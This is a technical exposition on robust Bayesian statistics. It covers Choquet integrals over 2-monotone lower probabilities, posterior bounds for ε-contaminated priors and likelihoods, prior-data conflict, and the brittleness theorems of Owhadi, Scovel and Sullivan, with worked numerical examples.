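These numbers are non-negative, because P̲ never falls when an event grows, and they sum to P̲(Sₙ) = 1. Every non-empty level set of f is one of the Sₖ, so its probability under p equals its lower probability. The expected value of f under p is therefore the Choquet integral.

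It remains to check that p belongs to the core, and this is where 2-monotonicity comes in. Take any non-empty event A and let xₖ be its last outcome in the numbering. The union of A and Sₖ₋₁ is Sₖ, and their intersection is A without xₖ. By 2-monotonicity,

P̲(Sₖ) + P̲(A without xₖ) ≥ P̲(A) + P̲(Sₖ₋₁),

and so P̲(A) − P̲(A without xₖ) ≤ p(xₖ). Now remove the outcomes of A one at a time, always taking the last, and add up the inequalities. The left-hand sides sum to P̲(A), and the right-hand sides sum to the probability of A under p. So p gives A at least its lower probability, as membership of the core requires.

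In the three-state case, the construction starts with state 3, which has the highest reward. It gives state 3 probability 0.18, state 2 probability 0.45 − 0.18 = 0.27, and state 1 probability 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. This is the baseline scaled by 0.9, with the contaminating 0.1 added to state 1, which has the smallest reward. The expected reward is 0.55 + 1.08 + 1.80 = 3.43.

On an infinite space, the key step in showing that the Choquet integral equals the lower expectation is a lemma that *On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities* (Augustin and Schollmeyer, 2021) takes from earlier work by Chateauneuf and Jaffray. If the credal set is relatively compact, its lower probability is 2-monotone if and only if, for every finite chain of nested events, some member of the set assigns every event in the chain its lower probability. A bounded function may have infinitely many level sets,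 but rounding its values down to multiples of 1/n leaves finitely many, so the lemma applies to the rounded function. Rounding changes both the Choquet integral and the lower expectation by at most 1/n, so letting n grow shows that the two are equal for the original function.

2-monotonicity is necessary for the Choquet integral to equal the lower expectation of every function. For two events A and B, let f count how many of them occur. Then f ≥ 1 on A ∪ B and f = 2 on A ∩ B, so its Choquet integral is P̲(A ∪ B) + P̲(A ∩ B). The lower expectation of a sum is at least the sum of the lower expectations, which here is P̲(A) + P̲(B) if P̲ is coherent. If the Choquet integral equals the lower expectation for every such f, then P̲(A ∪ B) + P̲(A ∩ B) ≥ P̲(A) + P̲(B) for all A and B, which is the definition of 2-monotonicity.

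### The two coins again

The set of distributions for two fair coins with unknown dependence is not 2-monotone, and we can see the resulting problem by considering the number of heads. Each toss is fair under every distribution in the set, so the expected number of heads is always 1, and the lower and upper expectations are both 1.

The Choquet integral has two layers, each of height 1. At least one head has lower probability 0.5 and two heads have lower probability 0, so the integral is 0.5, half the true lower expectation. With upper probabilities, the same calculation gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The interval from 0.5 to 1.5 is valid because it contains the correct value, but it makes the expectation look uncertain when it is known exactly.

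The construction in the proof also fails. If the results are ordered as two heads, heads then tails, tails then heads, and two tails, the first two form the event that the first toss is heads, which has lower probability 0.5. The construction therefore gives the four results probabilities 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Under this distribution the second toss never lands heads, although every member of the set makes it fair.

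### Additivity for functions that rise together

The Choquet integral of a sum is not always the sum of the integrals. Let g reverse the rewards of the three-state case, giving 10, 4 and 1. Its baseline expectation is 6.4 and its lower expectation is 0.9 × 6.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.86. The combined reward f + g gives 11, 8 and 11, and its lower expectation is 0.9 × 10.1 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.89, which is higher than 9.29, the sum of the separate lower expectations. Holding both rewards is a partial hedge because the worst contamination puts its mass on state 1 for f, state 3 for g and state 2 for the sum.

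The integral is additive if the two functions are comonotone, which means that one never falls when the other rises. If h takes the values 0, 1 and 2 in the three states, it is comonotone with f. Its lower expectation is 0.63, and that of f + h is 0.9 × 4.4 + 0.1 = 4.06, which equals 3.43 + 0.63. For a 2-monotone lower probability, this follows from the proof of the theorem, because comonotone functions allow a common numbering of the outcomes and the same distribution p therefore minimises both expectations. Additivity for comonotone functions holds for any capacity. For contamination sets a weaker condition is enough, because the closed form is additive whenever f and h have their smallest values at the same outcome.

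Comonotone additivity also explains the layers in the original calculation. The reward f is a constant 1, plus 3 on states 2 and 3, plus another 6 on state 3. These pieces are comonotone because the events are nested, so their lower expectations add up to 1 + 3 × 0.45 + 6 × 0.18. De Cooman and colleagues use the same decomposition in their proofs. David Schmeidler showed in 1986 that comonotone additivity nearly defines the integral. *Aggregate then evaluate* (2025) states his theorem this way: a rule that assigns a number to each function is a Choquet integral for some capacity if and only if it never falls when the function rises, is additive for comonotone functions, and assigns 1 to the constant 1.

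### What the integral saves

Without the theorem, finding a lower expectation over the core of a lower probability on n outcomes is a linear programme, with one unknown for each outcome and one constraint for each event other than the empty set and the whole space. With 20 outcomes, that is 1,048,574 constraints. The Choquet integral requires only sorting the 20 values of f and looking up at most 19 lower probabilities. For a contamination set, the baseline expectation and the smallest value of f are enough, so no sorting is needed. On the real line, one ordinary integral replaces a search over all contaminating distributions.

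Augustin and Schollmeyer point out that 2-monotonicity has no natural meaning in Walley's betting theory or in the frequentist theory of sets of probabilities. Many common models are still 2-monotone. They list the neighbourhoods used in robust statistics, models that bound the probability of each single outcome, and models that bound a distribution function from below and above.

When a lower probability is not 2-monotone, or has too many events to evaluate, a contamination set can serve as a substitute. Chau and colleagues keep the lower probability of each single outcome and set the contamination share ε to 1 minus their sum. For n outcomes, this takes n lower probabilities instead of 2ⁿ. The resulting set contains the original core, so its bounds are valid, but they may be loose. For the total variation neighbourhood of radius 0.1 around four equally likely outcomes, each single outcome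 has lower probability 0.15, so ε = 0.4. The substitute's probability interval for any event that is neither impossible nor certain then has width 0.4, twice the true width. For the two coins, every single result has lower probability 0, so ε = 1 and the lower bound on the expected number of heads falls to 0.

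## Posterior bounds when only the prior is contaminated

The Choquet integral gives the lowest and highest expectation of a quantity over a contamination set. A posterior probability is harder to bound because it is a ratio of two expectations, and the same prior determines both. For an event A, let L_A be the function that equals the likelihood L on A and 0 elsewhere, and let L_Aᶜ equal L outside A and 0 on A. Under a prior P, Bayes' rule gives

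P(A | y) = E_P(L_A) / [E_P(L_A) + E_P(L_Aᶜ)].

The lower posterior of A is the smallest value of this ratio over the set of priors, and the upper posterior is the largest.

### A ratio of two Choquet integrals

Dividing the top and bottom of the ratio by E_P(L_A) leaves the prior in only one place:

P(A | y) = 1 / (1 + E_P(L_Aᶜ) / E_P(L_A)).

The fraction on the right is the posterior odds against A, and the posterior probability is highest when these odds are lowest. No prior in the set can push the numerator of the odds below the lower expectation of L_Aᶜ, or the denominator above the upper expectation of L_A. Therefore

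P̄(A | y) ≤ P̄(L_A) / [P̄(L_A) + P̲(L_Aᶜ)].

This is the bound of Wasserman and Kadane, who write the two expectations as Choquet integrals: that of L_A with respect to the upper prior probability, and that of L_Aᶜ with respect to the lower. Caprio and colleagues, whose own theorem reduces to this one when the likelihood is exact, derive it from the odds in the same way. The matching lower bound comes from applying the result to Aᶜ and subtracting from 1:

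P̲(A | y) ≥ P̲(L_A) / [P̲(L_A) + P̄(L_Aᶜ)].

Each formula uses one upper and one lower expectation, which is easy to get wrong. Cuzzolin mistakenly prints the upper bound with only upper expectations. In the running example, with ε = 0.1, that version gives the classical 95% interval an upper probability of 0.886, which is less than its classical probability of 0.95.

### Why 2-alternation decides whether the bound is exact

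The derivation treats the two expectations separately, so the bound is exact only if a single prior can make E(L_A) as large as possible and E(L_Aᶜ) as small as possible. For t > 0, every event L_A ≥ t lies inside A and every event L_Aᶜ < t contains A, so together these events form one nested chain. If the upper prior probability is 2-alternating and the set of priors is compact and equal to its core, the previous section's lemma on nested events applies, again after rounding if there are infinitely many levels. The lemma gives a single prior that makes high values of L_A as probable as possible and high values of L_Aᶜ as improbable as possible, so the bound is exact.

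Without 2-alternation, there can be an event B inside a larger event D such that no single prior gives both their highest probabilities. Suppose the data have likelihood 1 on B and outside D, and likelihood 0 in between. The posterior probability of B is then P(B) / [P(B) + P(Dᶜ)]. To reach the bound, a prior would have to maximise P(B) and minimise P(Dᶜ), which is the same as maximising P(D). (If the smallest value of P(Dᶜ) is zero, the bound is 1, and a prior can reach it without maximising P(B).)

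The two fair coins with unknown dependence show how loose the bounds can be. Suppose we learn that the two tosses match. Under each member of the set, two heads and two tails have equal probability p, so the posterior probability of two heads is 1/2 whenever p is positive. But two heads has upper prior probability 1/2 and two tails has lower prior probability 0, so the upper bound is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0) = 1. The lower bound is 0 by the same reasoning, so the formula gives the interval from 0 to 1 even though the posterior probability is known exactly.

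To prove that 2-alternation is necessary as well as sufficient, Wasserman and Kadane also require the class of priors to be closed with respect to majorization, meaning it contains every probability that its upper probability dominates. They remark that their theorem can therefore be used to characterise 2-alternating capacities.

### The formulas for a contamination set

For a contamination set, the closed forms of the previous section give both expectations. The smallest value of L_A is 0 unless A is the whole space, so its lower expectation is (1 − ε) m(y) π₀(A | y), where m(y) π₀(A | y) is the part of the marginal likelihood that comes from A. The upper expectation of L_Aᶜ is (1 − ε) times the rest of m(y), plus ε times the highest likelihood outside A. Writing m for m(y), the lower posterior is

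P̲(A | y) = (1 − ε) m π₀(A | y) / [(1 − ε) m + ε sup L outside A].

The upper posterior comes from placing the contamination inside A:

P̄(A | y) = [(1 − ε) m π₀(A | y) + ε sup L inside A] / [(1 − ε) m + ε sup L inside A].

Huber published these formulas in 1973. In *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, Al-Labadi and Evans (2015) prove them without Choquet integrals by checking directly that moving contaminating mass out of A can only lower A's posterior probability.

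In the running example with x = 1, the classical 95% interval is (−0.93, 2.27) and m = 0.195. With ε = 0.1, the baseline contributes 0.9 × 0.195 = 0.1755 to the marginal likelihood, of which 0.1667 comes from inside the interval. Outside the interval, the likelihood is highest at the upper end, where it is 0.179. Inside, it is highest at θ = 1, where it is 0.399. The bounds are

- lower: 0.1667 / (0.1755 + 0.0179) = 0.862,
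- upper: (0.1667 + 0.0399) / (0.1755 + 0.0399) = 0.959.

An interval with a nominal probability of 95% therefore has a probability between 86% and 96%. The range extends much further down than up because the classical probability is already close to 1.

The observation raises the bounds on the probability that θ > 0 from [0.45, 0.55] to [0.70, 0.83], which is a slightly wider interval. The upper probability that θ > 6 falls from 0.10001 to less than one in a million, because x = 1 is very unlikely when θ is that large. The contaminated prior puts no finite bounds on the prior mean of θ, but the posterior mean lies between 0.58 and 0.83, compared with a classical value of 0.67. The posterior mean is bounded because prior mass placed at a distant θ has a posterior weight proportional to L(θ), which shrinks much faster than θ grows.

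### Updating more than once

The lower posterior of a contamination set is itself 2-monotone. To prove this, write it as

P̲(A | y) = π₀(A | y) [1 − w(A)],

where w(A) is the posterior weight of the worst contamination, ε sup L outside A divided by the whole denominator of the lower posterior. This weight is 0 for the whole space and never rises when A grows, because a larger event leaves fewer places for the contamination.

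Take two events and name them so that w(A) ≥ w(B). A point outside A ∩ B is outside A or outside B, so w(A ∩ B) = w(A). A point outside A ∪ B is outside both, so w(A ∪ B) ≤ w(B). Substituting these into the lower posteriors and using the additivity of π₀(· | y) gives

P̲(A ∪ B | y) + P̲(A ∩ B | y) − P̲(A | y) − P̲(B | y) ≥ [π₀(A | y) − π₀(A ∩ B | y)] [w(A) − w(B)].

Both factors on the right are non-negative, so the lower posterior is 2-monotone. Caprio and colleagues attribute the general result to Walley and to Wasserman and Kadane, who showed that if an upper prior is 2-alternating, so is the upper posterior after Bayesian updating. They conclude that an analyst can apply the theorem again to the next observation, using the last upper posterior as the new upper prior.

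Repeating the calculation after each observation gives valid bounds, but they can be wider than necessary. Consider three states with baseline probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and ε = 0.1. The first observation has likelihoods 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the second has 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The product is 0.25 in every state, so the two observations together are uninformative, and the probability of state 3 should return to its prior interval, [0.18, 0.28]. If the analyst keeps only the lower and upper probabilities after the first observation and updates them with the second, the interval is instead [0.169, 0.284].

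The extra width arises because the set of posteriors is smaller than the core of its lower probability. Before the data, every contamination has weight ε. Afterwards, its weight depends on how well it predicted the data, and the lower probabilities of events do not fully capture this dependence. Multiplying the likelihoods of all the observations and applying the formula once to the original contamination set easily avoids the extra width.

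### When the prior and the data conflict

Suppose that the observation in the running example is x = 4 instead of 1. The classical posterior is N(8/3, 2/3), with a 95% interval of (1.07, 4.27), exactly as wide as before. The marginal likelihood has fallen from 0.195 to 0.016, however, and the upper end of the interval is now close to the peak of the likelihood. The highest likelihood outside the interval is 0.385, so the lower bound is

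0.0137 / (0.0144 + 0.0385) = 0.26.

The upper bound is 0.99. The prior that gives the lower bound puts 90% of its mass in the baseline and 10% in a lump just above 4.27. The observation x = 4 is about 24 times as likely under that lump as under the baseline, so the lump's share rises from 10% to 73% after the observation. The classical posterior keeps the other 27% of the weight, so the lower bound is 95% of 27%, or 26%. When x = 1, the corresponding lump is just above 2.27. The observation is slightly less likely under this lump than under the baseline, so the lump's share falls from 10% to 9%.

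Statisticians call this situation prior-data conflict: the data favour parameter values to which the prior gives little probability. Al-Labadi and Evans connect it to robustness through the ratio m_Q(y) / m(y), which compares how well a contamination Q and the baseline prior predicted the data. They measure the evidence for a value of θ by the relative belief ratio, its posterior density divided by its prior density, which equals L(θ) / m(y). For small ε, contaminating the prior with Q changes this ratio by a relative amount of about

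ε |1 − m_Q(y) / m(y)|.

The largest possible value of m_Q / m belongs to a Q concentrated at the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂:

sup over Q of m_Q(y) / m(y) = L(θ̂) / m(y).

A small marginal likelihood makes this number large. The same number limits how far the lower posterior can fall, since the highest likelihood outside A is at most L(θ̂):

P̲(A | y) ≥ π₀(A | y) / [1 + (ε / (1 − ε)) L(θ̂) / m(y)].

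In the running example, L(θ̂) / m(y) is √3 e^(x²/6), which equals 2.05 at x = 1 and 24.9 at x = 4. The formula then guarantees a lower bound of at least 0.77 at x = 1 but only 0.25 at x = 4.

Al-Labadi and Evans detect conflict between the prior and the data with the prior predictive probability of data at least as improbable as those observed. They drew 20 observations from N(0, 1), used the prior N(0.5, 1) for the mean, and found that this tail probability was 0.81 and the worst-case ratio was 4.71. When they drew the 20 observations from N(4, 1) instead, the tail probability was 0.0005 and the ratio was 2,097. In a second experiment, they used a beta(5, 20) prior, with mean 0.2, for a success rate. The ratio was 1.42 after 3 successes in 20 trials and 46,396 after 17.

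The ratio depends on the sample size as well as on conflict. In the first normal sample, the ratio is 4.71, most of which is due to the sample-size factor √21 ≈ 4.58. That factor would be present even if the sample mean equalled the prior mean. The check can also give a mild result when the bounds are poor. At x = 4 in the running example, the lower bound is already 0.26, but the tail probability is about 0.02, which many analysts would treat as a warning rather than a reason to discard the prior.

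The lower bound falls at x = 4 partly because of the choice of interval. Al-Labadi and Evans show that, among all sets with a given posterior probability of at least 1/2, the set of parameter values with the highest relative belief ratios has the narrowest range of posterior probabilities. For the full parameter θ, these are the values with the highest likelihood, a case that Wasserman covered in 1989. At x = 1, the 95% set of this kind is (−0.73, 2.73), which raises the lower bound from 0.86 to 0.90. At x = 4, it is (1.32, 6.68), which raises the lower bound from 0.26 to 0.88.

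This interval is two-thirds wider than the classical one, but it contains every value that the data support well, so a contaminating prior cannot put its mass on such a value outside the interval. An analyst reporting a robust interval after a moderate conflict should therefore centre it on the data, even though the classical posterior is centred elsewhere. This interval also fails under a severe conflict, since its lower posterior probability is 0.016 at x = 10.

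### Ruling out implausible contaminations

Nobody would have proposed the lump just above 4.27 as a prior before seeing the data, and its location depends on the interval whose probability we are bounding. Ruggeri (2018), in *Bayesian Robustness*, lists contamination by all probability measures among the "useless" classes for which ranges are easy to compute, and contrasts these with meaningful classes for which ranges are hard to compute.

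The objection is weaker when the bounds are narrow. If even absurd priors cannot change the conclusion, reasonable ones cannot either, and the analyst learns this from a one-line formula. When the bounds are wide, the analyst does not know whether plausible priors or only absurd ones cause the width. In that case, Ruggeri advises narrowing the class or collecting more data.

Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, had already studied two narrower classes alongside the unrestricted one. One requires the contamination to be symmetric and unimodal (single-peaked); the other allows any contamination that leaves the whole prior unimodal. Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, worked out the ranges of posterior means, variances and probabilities for unimodal and symmetric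 unimodal contaminations.

Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, requires the contaminated prior to be unimodal with the same mode as the baseline. Mass cannot concentrate at a point away from the mode, because the density cannot rise on either side of it. The prior that maximises the posterior probability of an interval equals (1 − ε)π₀ except on one stretch where it is flat, and the minimising prior has at most two such stretches. Finding the minimum requires a search over up to three variables.

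Sivaganesan's first example has the same prior, likelihood and ε as the running example. Sivaganesan reports that the posterior probability of the 95% interval ranges from 0.945 to 0.951 at x = 1 and from 0.861 to 0.963 at x = 3, but these ranges are too narrow. At x = 1, the paper's own maximising prior is flat from 0 to 1.81 and adds 0.0356 to the marginal likelihood, all of it from inside the interval. The posterior probability is therefore (0.1667 + 0.0356) / (0.1755 + 0.0356) = 0.958. The printed formula divides the baseline terms by ε but not the contamination terms, and using it as printed reproduces the reported 0.951. The table gives recalculated ranges for the classical 95% interval.

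| Observation | Classical 95% interval | Arbitrary contamination | Unimodal prior with mode 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | (−0.93, 2.27) | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.91 to 0.96 |
| x = 3 | (0.40, 3.60) | 0.55 to 0.97 | 0.79 to 0.97 |
| x = 4 | (1.07, 4.27) | 0.26 to 0.99 | 0.64 to 0.98 |

The restriction roughly halves the width of the range in each case, almost entirely by raising the lower bound, but it does not remove the effect of conflict. At x = 4 the worst unimodal prior is flat from about 2.8 to 6.2. It has a heavier right tail, but an analyst could reasonably have held it, so the lower bound of 0.64 is much harder to dismiss than the unrestricted bound of 0.26.

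Posterior means show a similar pattern. Ruggeri reports calculations by Shyamalkumar for the prior N(0, 1), a normal likelihood with variance 1 and ε = 0.1. At x = 4, where the classical posterior mean is 2, the posterior mean ranges roughly from 1.9 to 4.5 for arbitrary contaminations and from 2.0 to 3.3 for symmetric unimodal ones.

Shape restrictions also narrow the posterior bounds for sets of priors that are not contamination sets. In an example from Berger and O'Hagan that Ruggeri reproduces, the analyst fixes only the prior probabilities of six intervals, at the values they have under N(0, 2), and observes x = 1.5. The posterior probability that θ lies between 1 and 2 is 0.39 under the normal prior. It ranges from 0.27 to 0.63 over all priors with those six probabilities, but only from 0.35 to 0.47 over the unimodal ones.

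An analyst who believes that θ has a single most plausible value, with plausibility declining away from it, should impose this restriction, because the bounds are needlessly wide without it. But if the analyst suspects that θ may come from a separate second group, such as patients with an undiagnosed condition, there is a reason to allow a second peak, and a lump of prior mass near 4.27 is not absurd.

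### Letting the data choose the prior

Berger and Berliner spend more of their paper on a different use of the contamination set, selecting a single good prior from it after seeing the data. They choose the type-II maximum likelihood prior, the member of the set with the largest marginal likelihood. This method maximizes over priors, whereas ordinary maximum likelihood maximizes over parameter values. It is closely related to empirical Bayes, which also estimates the prior from the data.

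The marginal likelihood of a contaminated prior is (1 − ε)m + ε m_Q, so the Q that maximises it is the one that maximises m_Q. If Q is unrestricted, it is a point mass at the maximum-likelihood estimate, which in the running example is x itself. At x = 1, this point mass has 19% of the posterior weight, and the posterior mean moves only from 0.67 to 0.73. At x = 4 it has 73% of the weight, and the mean moves from 2.67 to 3.65. At x = 6 it has 99%, and the mean moves from 4.0 to 5.97. With the selected prior, the posterior thus stays close to the baseline posterior only when the baseline predicts the data well. The Cauchy prior with the same quartiles as N(0, 2) behaves in much the same way.

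The resulting posterior is still a poor description of uncertainty, since it gives 73% probability to the single value θ = 4 after one noisy observation. Requiring the prior to be unimodal with mode 0 removes this point mass. If the likelihood is also unimodal, the best prior again equals (1 − ε)π₀ except on one interval, where its density is constant. At x = 4, this interval runs from about 2.4 to 4.7, and the posterior mean is about 3.5.

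A type-II maximum likelihood prior cannot replace the bounds. With unrestricted contaminations, this prior produces the upper posterior probability of every event containing θ̂. At x = 4, it gives the classical 95% interval a posterior probability of 0.99, while another prior in the same set gives it 0.26.

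## What changes when the likelihood is contaminated too

The posterior bounds in the previous section assume an exact likelihood. In 2023, Caprio and colleagues extended them to a set of likelihoods, with a formula that looks almost the same. But "contaminated likelihood" can refer to several models, and some make the analyst's conclusions much more robust than others.

### A theorem for sets of priors and likelihoods

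Let L̄(θ) be the highest likelihood that any member of the set gives to θ, and L̲(θ) the lowest. As before, a subscript A means that the function keeps its values on A and equals 0 elsewhere. The theorem states that

P̄(A | y) ≤ P̄(L̄_A) / [P̄(L̄_A) + P̲(L̲_Aᶜ)].

Applying this to Aᶜ and subtracting from 1 gives the lower bound:

P̲(A | y) ≥ P̲(L̲_A) / [P̲(L̲_A) + P̄(L̄_Aᶜ)].

The proof adds one step to the argument for an exact likelihood. This step puts the lowest likelihood in the numerator and the highest in the denominator of the posterior odds against A, E_P(L_Aᶜ) / E_P(L_A), which can only reduce the odds. As before, the two expectations are Choquet integrals if the upper prior probability is 2-alternating.

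In the running example with x = 1, ε = 0.1, η = 0.05 and contaminating densities of height at most 1, L̲ = 0.95L and L̄ = 0.95L + 0.05. For the classical 95% interval, P̲(L̲_A) is 0.158 and P̄(L̄_Aᶜ) is 0.044, so the lower bound on its posterior probability is 0.158 / (0.158 + 0.044) = 0.78. The upper bound is 0.97. With only the prior contaminated, the bounds were 0.86 and 0.96.

The theorem assumes that every likelihood in the set is bounded. Caprio and colleagues suggest applying it to contaminated normal priors and likelihoods in process control, and they truncate the normal distributions to satisfy this assumption. But a normal likelihood with a fixed variance is already bounded, with a peak of 0.40 in the running example. L̄ is infinite everywhere unless the heights of the contaminations have a common limit, and truncating the baseline does not impose one.

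### When the bound is exact

Caprio and colleagues also state that the bound is exact whenever the upper prior probability is 2-alternating, but an example shows that this condition is not enough. Suppose a patient has a disease with probability 1/2. A test has the same probability of being positive whether or not the patient is ill, and the analyst knows only that this probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. A positive result is uninformative under every likelihood in the set, so the posterior probability of disease is exactly 1/2. The formula, however, gives an upper bound of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8 and a lower bound of 0.2. The example meets the condition because its prior is a single probability, which is always 2-alternating. Its set of likelihoods is also closed, convex and bounded.

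To reach the bound of 0.8, a positive result would need probability 0.8 for ill patients and 0.2 for healthy ones, which the example rules out. In general, reaching the bound requires a likelihood that equals L̄ on A and L̲ outside it. If the set contains this likelihood, the analyst can treat it as the exact likelihood, and Wasserman and Kadane's theorem then shows that some prior attains the bound. The set always contains it if the analyst may choose the likelihood separately at each parameter value.

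The published proof relies instead on the claim that the set, being compact, must contain L̄ and L̲. Compactness does not imply this, and in the example the set contains both but not the splice. Another step treats every likelihood in the set as if it came arbitrarily close to the upper expectation of L̄_A, which would make the choice of likelihood irrelevant. The inequality still holds, so the formula always gives valid bounds, though they may be too wide.

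The proof that the upper posterior is again 2-alternating has a related gap. It applies a result for one fixed likelihood to the splice, but the splice changes with the event A, and 2-alternation involves comparing different events. The conclusion still holds for a single prior when the likelihoods are chosen separately.

Some sets of likelihoods used in practice do not allow separate choices. In *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) train several neural networks from different random seeds, obtain a likelihood for the whole training set from each, and take all mixtures of these likelihoods. For a single prior, the posterior under a mixture is a weighted average of the posteriors under the individual likelihoods. The exact bounds on a posterior probability are therefore its smallest and largest values under the individual likelihoods,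 which the analyst can find by applying Bayes' rule once for each likelihood.

The loss from using the general formula can be small. If the set in the running example contains the mixtures of the likelihoods for noise variances 1 and 4, the classical 95% interval has an exact range of 0.817 to 0.950. The formula gives 0.810 to 0.952.

### The same contamination for every parameter value

Perhaps the simplest model of a contaminated likelihood is a recording error that has nothing to do with θ. With probability 1 − η the observation comes from the baseline model, and with probability η it comes from a density s that is the same for every θ. The likelihood is then (1 − η)L(θ) + η s(y). Multiplying by the prior and normalising gives

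π(θ | y) = [(1 − η)L(θ)π₀(θ) + η s(y)π₀(θ)] / [(1 − η)m(y) + η s(y)].

By Bayes' rule, L(θ)π₀(θ) equals m(y)π₀(θ | y), so

π(θ | y) = (1 − λ) π₀(θ | y) + λ π₀(θ), where λ = η s(y) / [(1 − η)m(y) + η s(y)].

The posterior is a mixture of the classical posterior and the prior. The weight on the prior, λ, is the probability, given the data, that the observation was an error. If it was an error, the analyst has learned nothing and should return to the prior.

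At x = 1, with η = 0.05 and s(1) = 1, λ is 0.05 / (0.185 + 0.05) = 0.21. The classical 95% interval has prior probability 0.691, so its posterior probability is 0.79 × 0.95 + 0.21 × 0.691 = 0.895. A lower s(1) gives a posterior probability between 0.895 and 0.95. Caprio and colleagues used a bounded-spike model of this kind in 2026.

When the prior and the data conflict, contaminating the likelihood moves the posterior mean away from the observation, whereas contaminating the prior moves it closer. At x = 4, the baseline marginal likelihood is only 0.016, so an error becomes the better explanation and λ rises to 0.77. The posterior mean falls from 2.67 to 0.62, while the prior contamination that best fitted the same observation raised it to 3.65. An analyst who doubts both the prior and the observation therefore has to accept a wide range of answers.

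### A different contamination for each parameter value

Errors can also depend on θ. An instrument that occasionally reports twice the true value produces contaminated readings centred on 2θ, so a single density s cannot represent them. An analyst who knows little about how the errors arise might allow a separate contaminating density for each θ, with a common limit M on their heights.

The worst case for an event A then has no contamination at y for parameter values inside A and the largest allowed density for those outside. With a single prior, the lower posterior is

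P̲(A | y) = (1 − η) m π₀(A | y) / [(1 − η) m + η M π₀(Aᶜ)].

In the running example with M = 1, the lower posterior is 0.176 / (0.185 + 0.05 × 0.309) = 0.877, compared with 0.895 for a common contamination. The upper posterior rises from 0.95 to 0.958, because the contamination may now give higher likelihood to values inside the interval. These bounds are exact because the likelihood can be chosen separately at each θ. For a common contamination, the general formula would give the same bounds, which would be slightly too wide.

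### Contaminating the sample or each observation

With several observations, the analyst has to decide what η refers to. In 2026, Caprio and colleagues put their contamination set on the whole vector of observations, so with probability η the entire sample may come from another distribution. They also interpret η as a bound on the fraction of corrupted observations, but that fits Huber's outlier model, in which each observation has its own chance of being corrupted. If ten independent observations each have a 5% chance of corruption, the chance that at least one is corrupted is 40%. For 100 observations, it is 99.4%.

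Suppose the observations are 0, 1, 2 and 9, with the prior N(0, 2) and baseline noise variance 1. Let η = 0.05, and let a contaminated value be uniform between −10 and 10. The classical posterior mean is 2.67. If contamination affects the whole sample at once, the 9 makes the baseline explanation so improbable that the model discards the three good observations too. The posterior is then almost the same as the prior, with a mean of about 0. If contamination affects each observation separately, the posterior mean is 0.85, close to the 0.86 from deleting the 9.

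The separate model is harder to compute, because its likelihood is a product:

∏ [(1 − η) f(yᵢ | θ) + η s(yᵢ)].

Multiplying this out for n observations gives 2ⁿ terms, one for each way of dividing the sample into good and bad values. Finding bounds over a set of densities is also harder. With one observation, a posterior probability is a ratio of two linear functions of the sampling density. Basu, in *Posterior Sensitivity to the Sampling Distribution*, notes that this fails for several independent observations and proposes a steepest-descent search for the range of the posterior probability.

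### What happens without a limit on the contaminating density

The limit M = 1 strongly affects the figures above. The table gives the range for the classical 95% interval at x = 1, with η = 0.05 and an uncontaminated prior.

| Largest contaminating density | Same contamination for every θ | Separate contamination for each θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.895 to 0.950 | 0.877 to 0.958 |
| 10 | 0.761 to 0.950 | 0.518 to 0.983 |
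| 100 | 0.700 to 0.950 | 0.102 to 0.997 |
| No limit | 0.691 to 0.950 | 0 to 1 |

As the limit M rises, a common contamination can at worst make the observation uninformative, so the lower bound approaches the prior probability, 0.691. Separate contaminations can make the observation arbitrarily strong evidence against any event, so the bounds become vacuous. A smaller η does not prevent this, because only the product ηM matters. With η = 0.001, an M of about 570 is enough to reduce the lower bound to 0.5.

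Formal sensitivity analyses of the likelihood have been uncommon. Jewson describes Lavine's 1991 work as the most extensive example, and adds that different models often lack equivalent parameters, which makes their posteriors hard to compare. Another difficulty, illustrated in the table, is that a class of likelihoods can look like a small neighbourhood of the baseline and still give useless bounds.

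### The brittleness theorems

In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) prove a general result of this kind. They start from a parametric model and a prior, and allow each distribution in the model to move by a small distance α. The distance can be total variation or the Prokhorov metric, which also treats two distributions as close if moving probability a short way turns one into the other. The analyst observes each data point only to within a radius δ.

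The theorem's main condition is that the largest probability any distribution in the model gives to any ball of radius δ tends to 0 as δ shrinks. Then, for every α, there is a precision beyond which the posterior values of a quantity of interest cover at least the whole range it had under the baseline prior. This holds for every data set and every sample size. Two analysts with almost identical models can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

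Owhadi and colleagues call the condition extremely weak. The running example satisfies it because the noise variance is fixed. A normal model whose variance may be arbitrarily close to 0 fails it, because some of its members put almost all their probability in a tiny ball. Data with finitely many outcomes, such as coin tosses, also fail it, and Owhadi and colleagues accept that Bayesian inference is robust in that case.

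Their illustration uses a gap in the density instead of a spike. The data point is 0.5, the unknown distribution lies on the interval from 0 to 1, and the quantity of interest is its mean. One model gives a posterior mean of 1/2. A second model has almost the same densities, but for all parameter values below 0.999 it multiplies the density in a narrow gap around 0.5 by 10⁻⁹. The observation then nearly rules out every parameter value below 0.999, and the posterior mean is close to 1.

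A contamination set excludes such gaps because the likelihood is never below (1 − η)L(θ), but a total variation neighbourhood allows them. In the running example, a gap of width 0.125 around x = 1 removes at most 0.05 of the probability under any θ. The neighbourhood therefore includes likelihoods that make the observation impossible for every θ in the classical 95% interval, which reduces the interval's posterior probability to 0. Limiting the height of the densities would not prevent this, because it requires no high density. Useful bounds need both a lower and an upper limit on the likelihood, and a contamination set with a height limit has both.

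A second theorem applies when the analyst specifies only some features of the prior. In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) consider an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The analyst specifies a joint prior for its first k moments and leaves the rest of the prior unspecified. However large k is, the lowest and highest posterior values of the mean approach 0 and 1 as the measurements become more precise.

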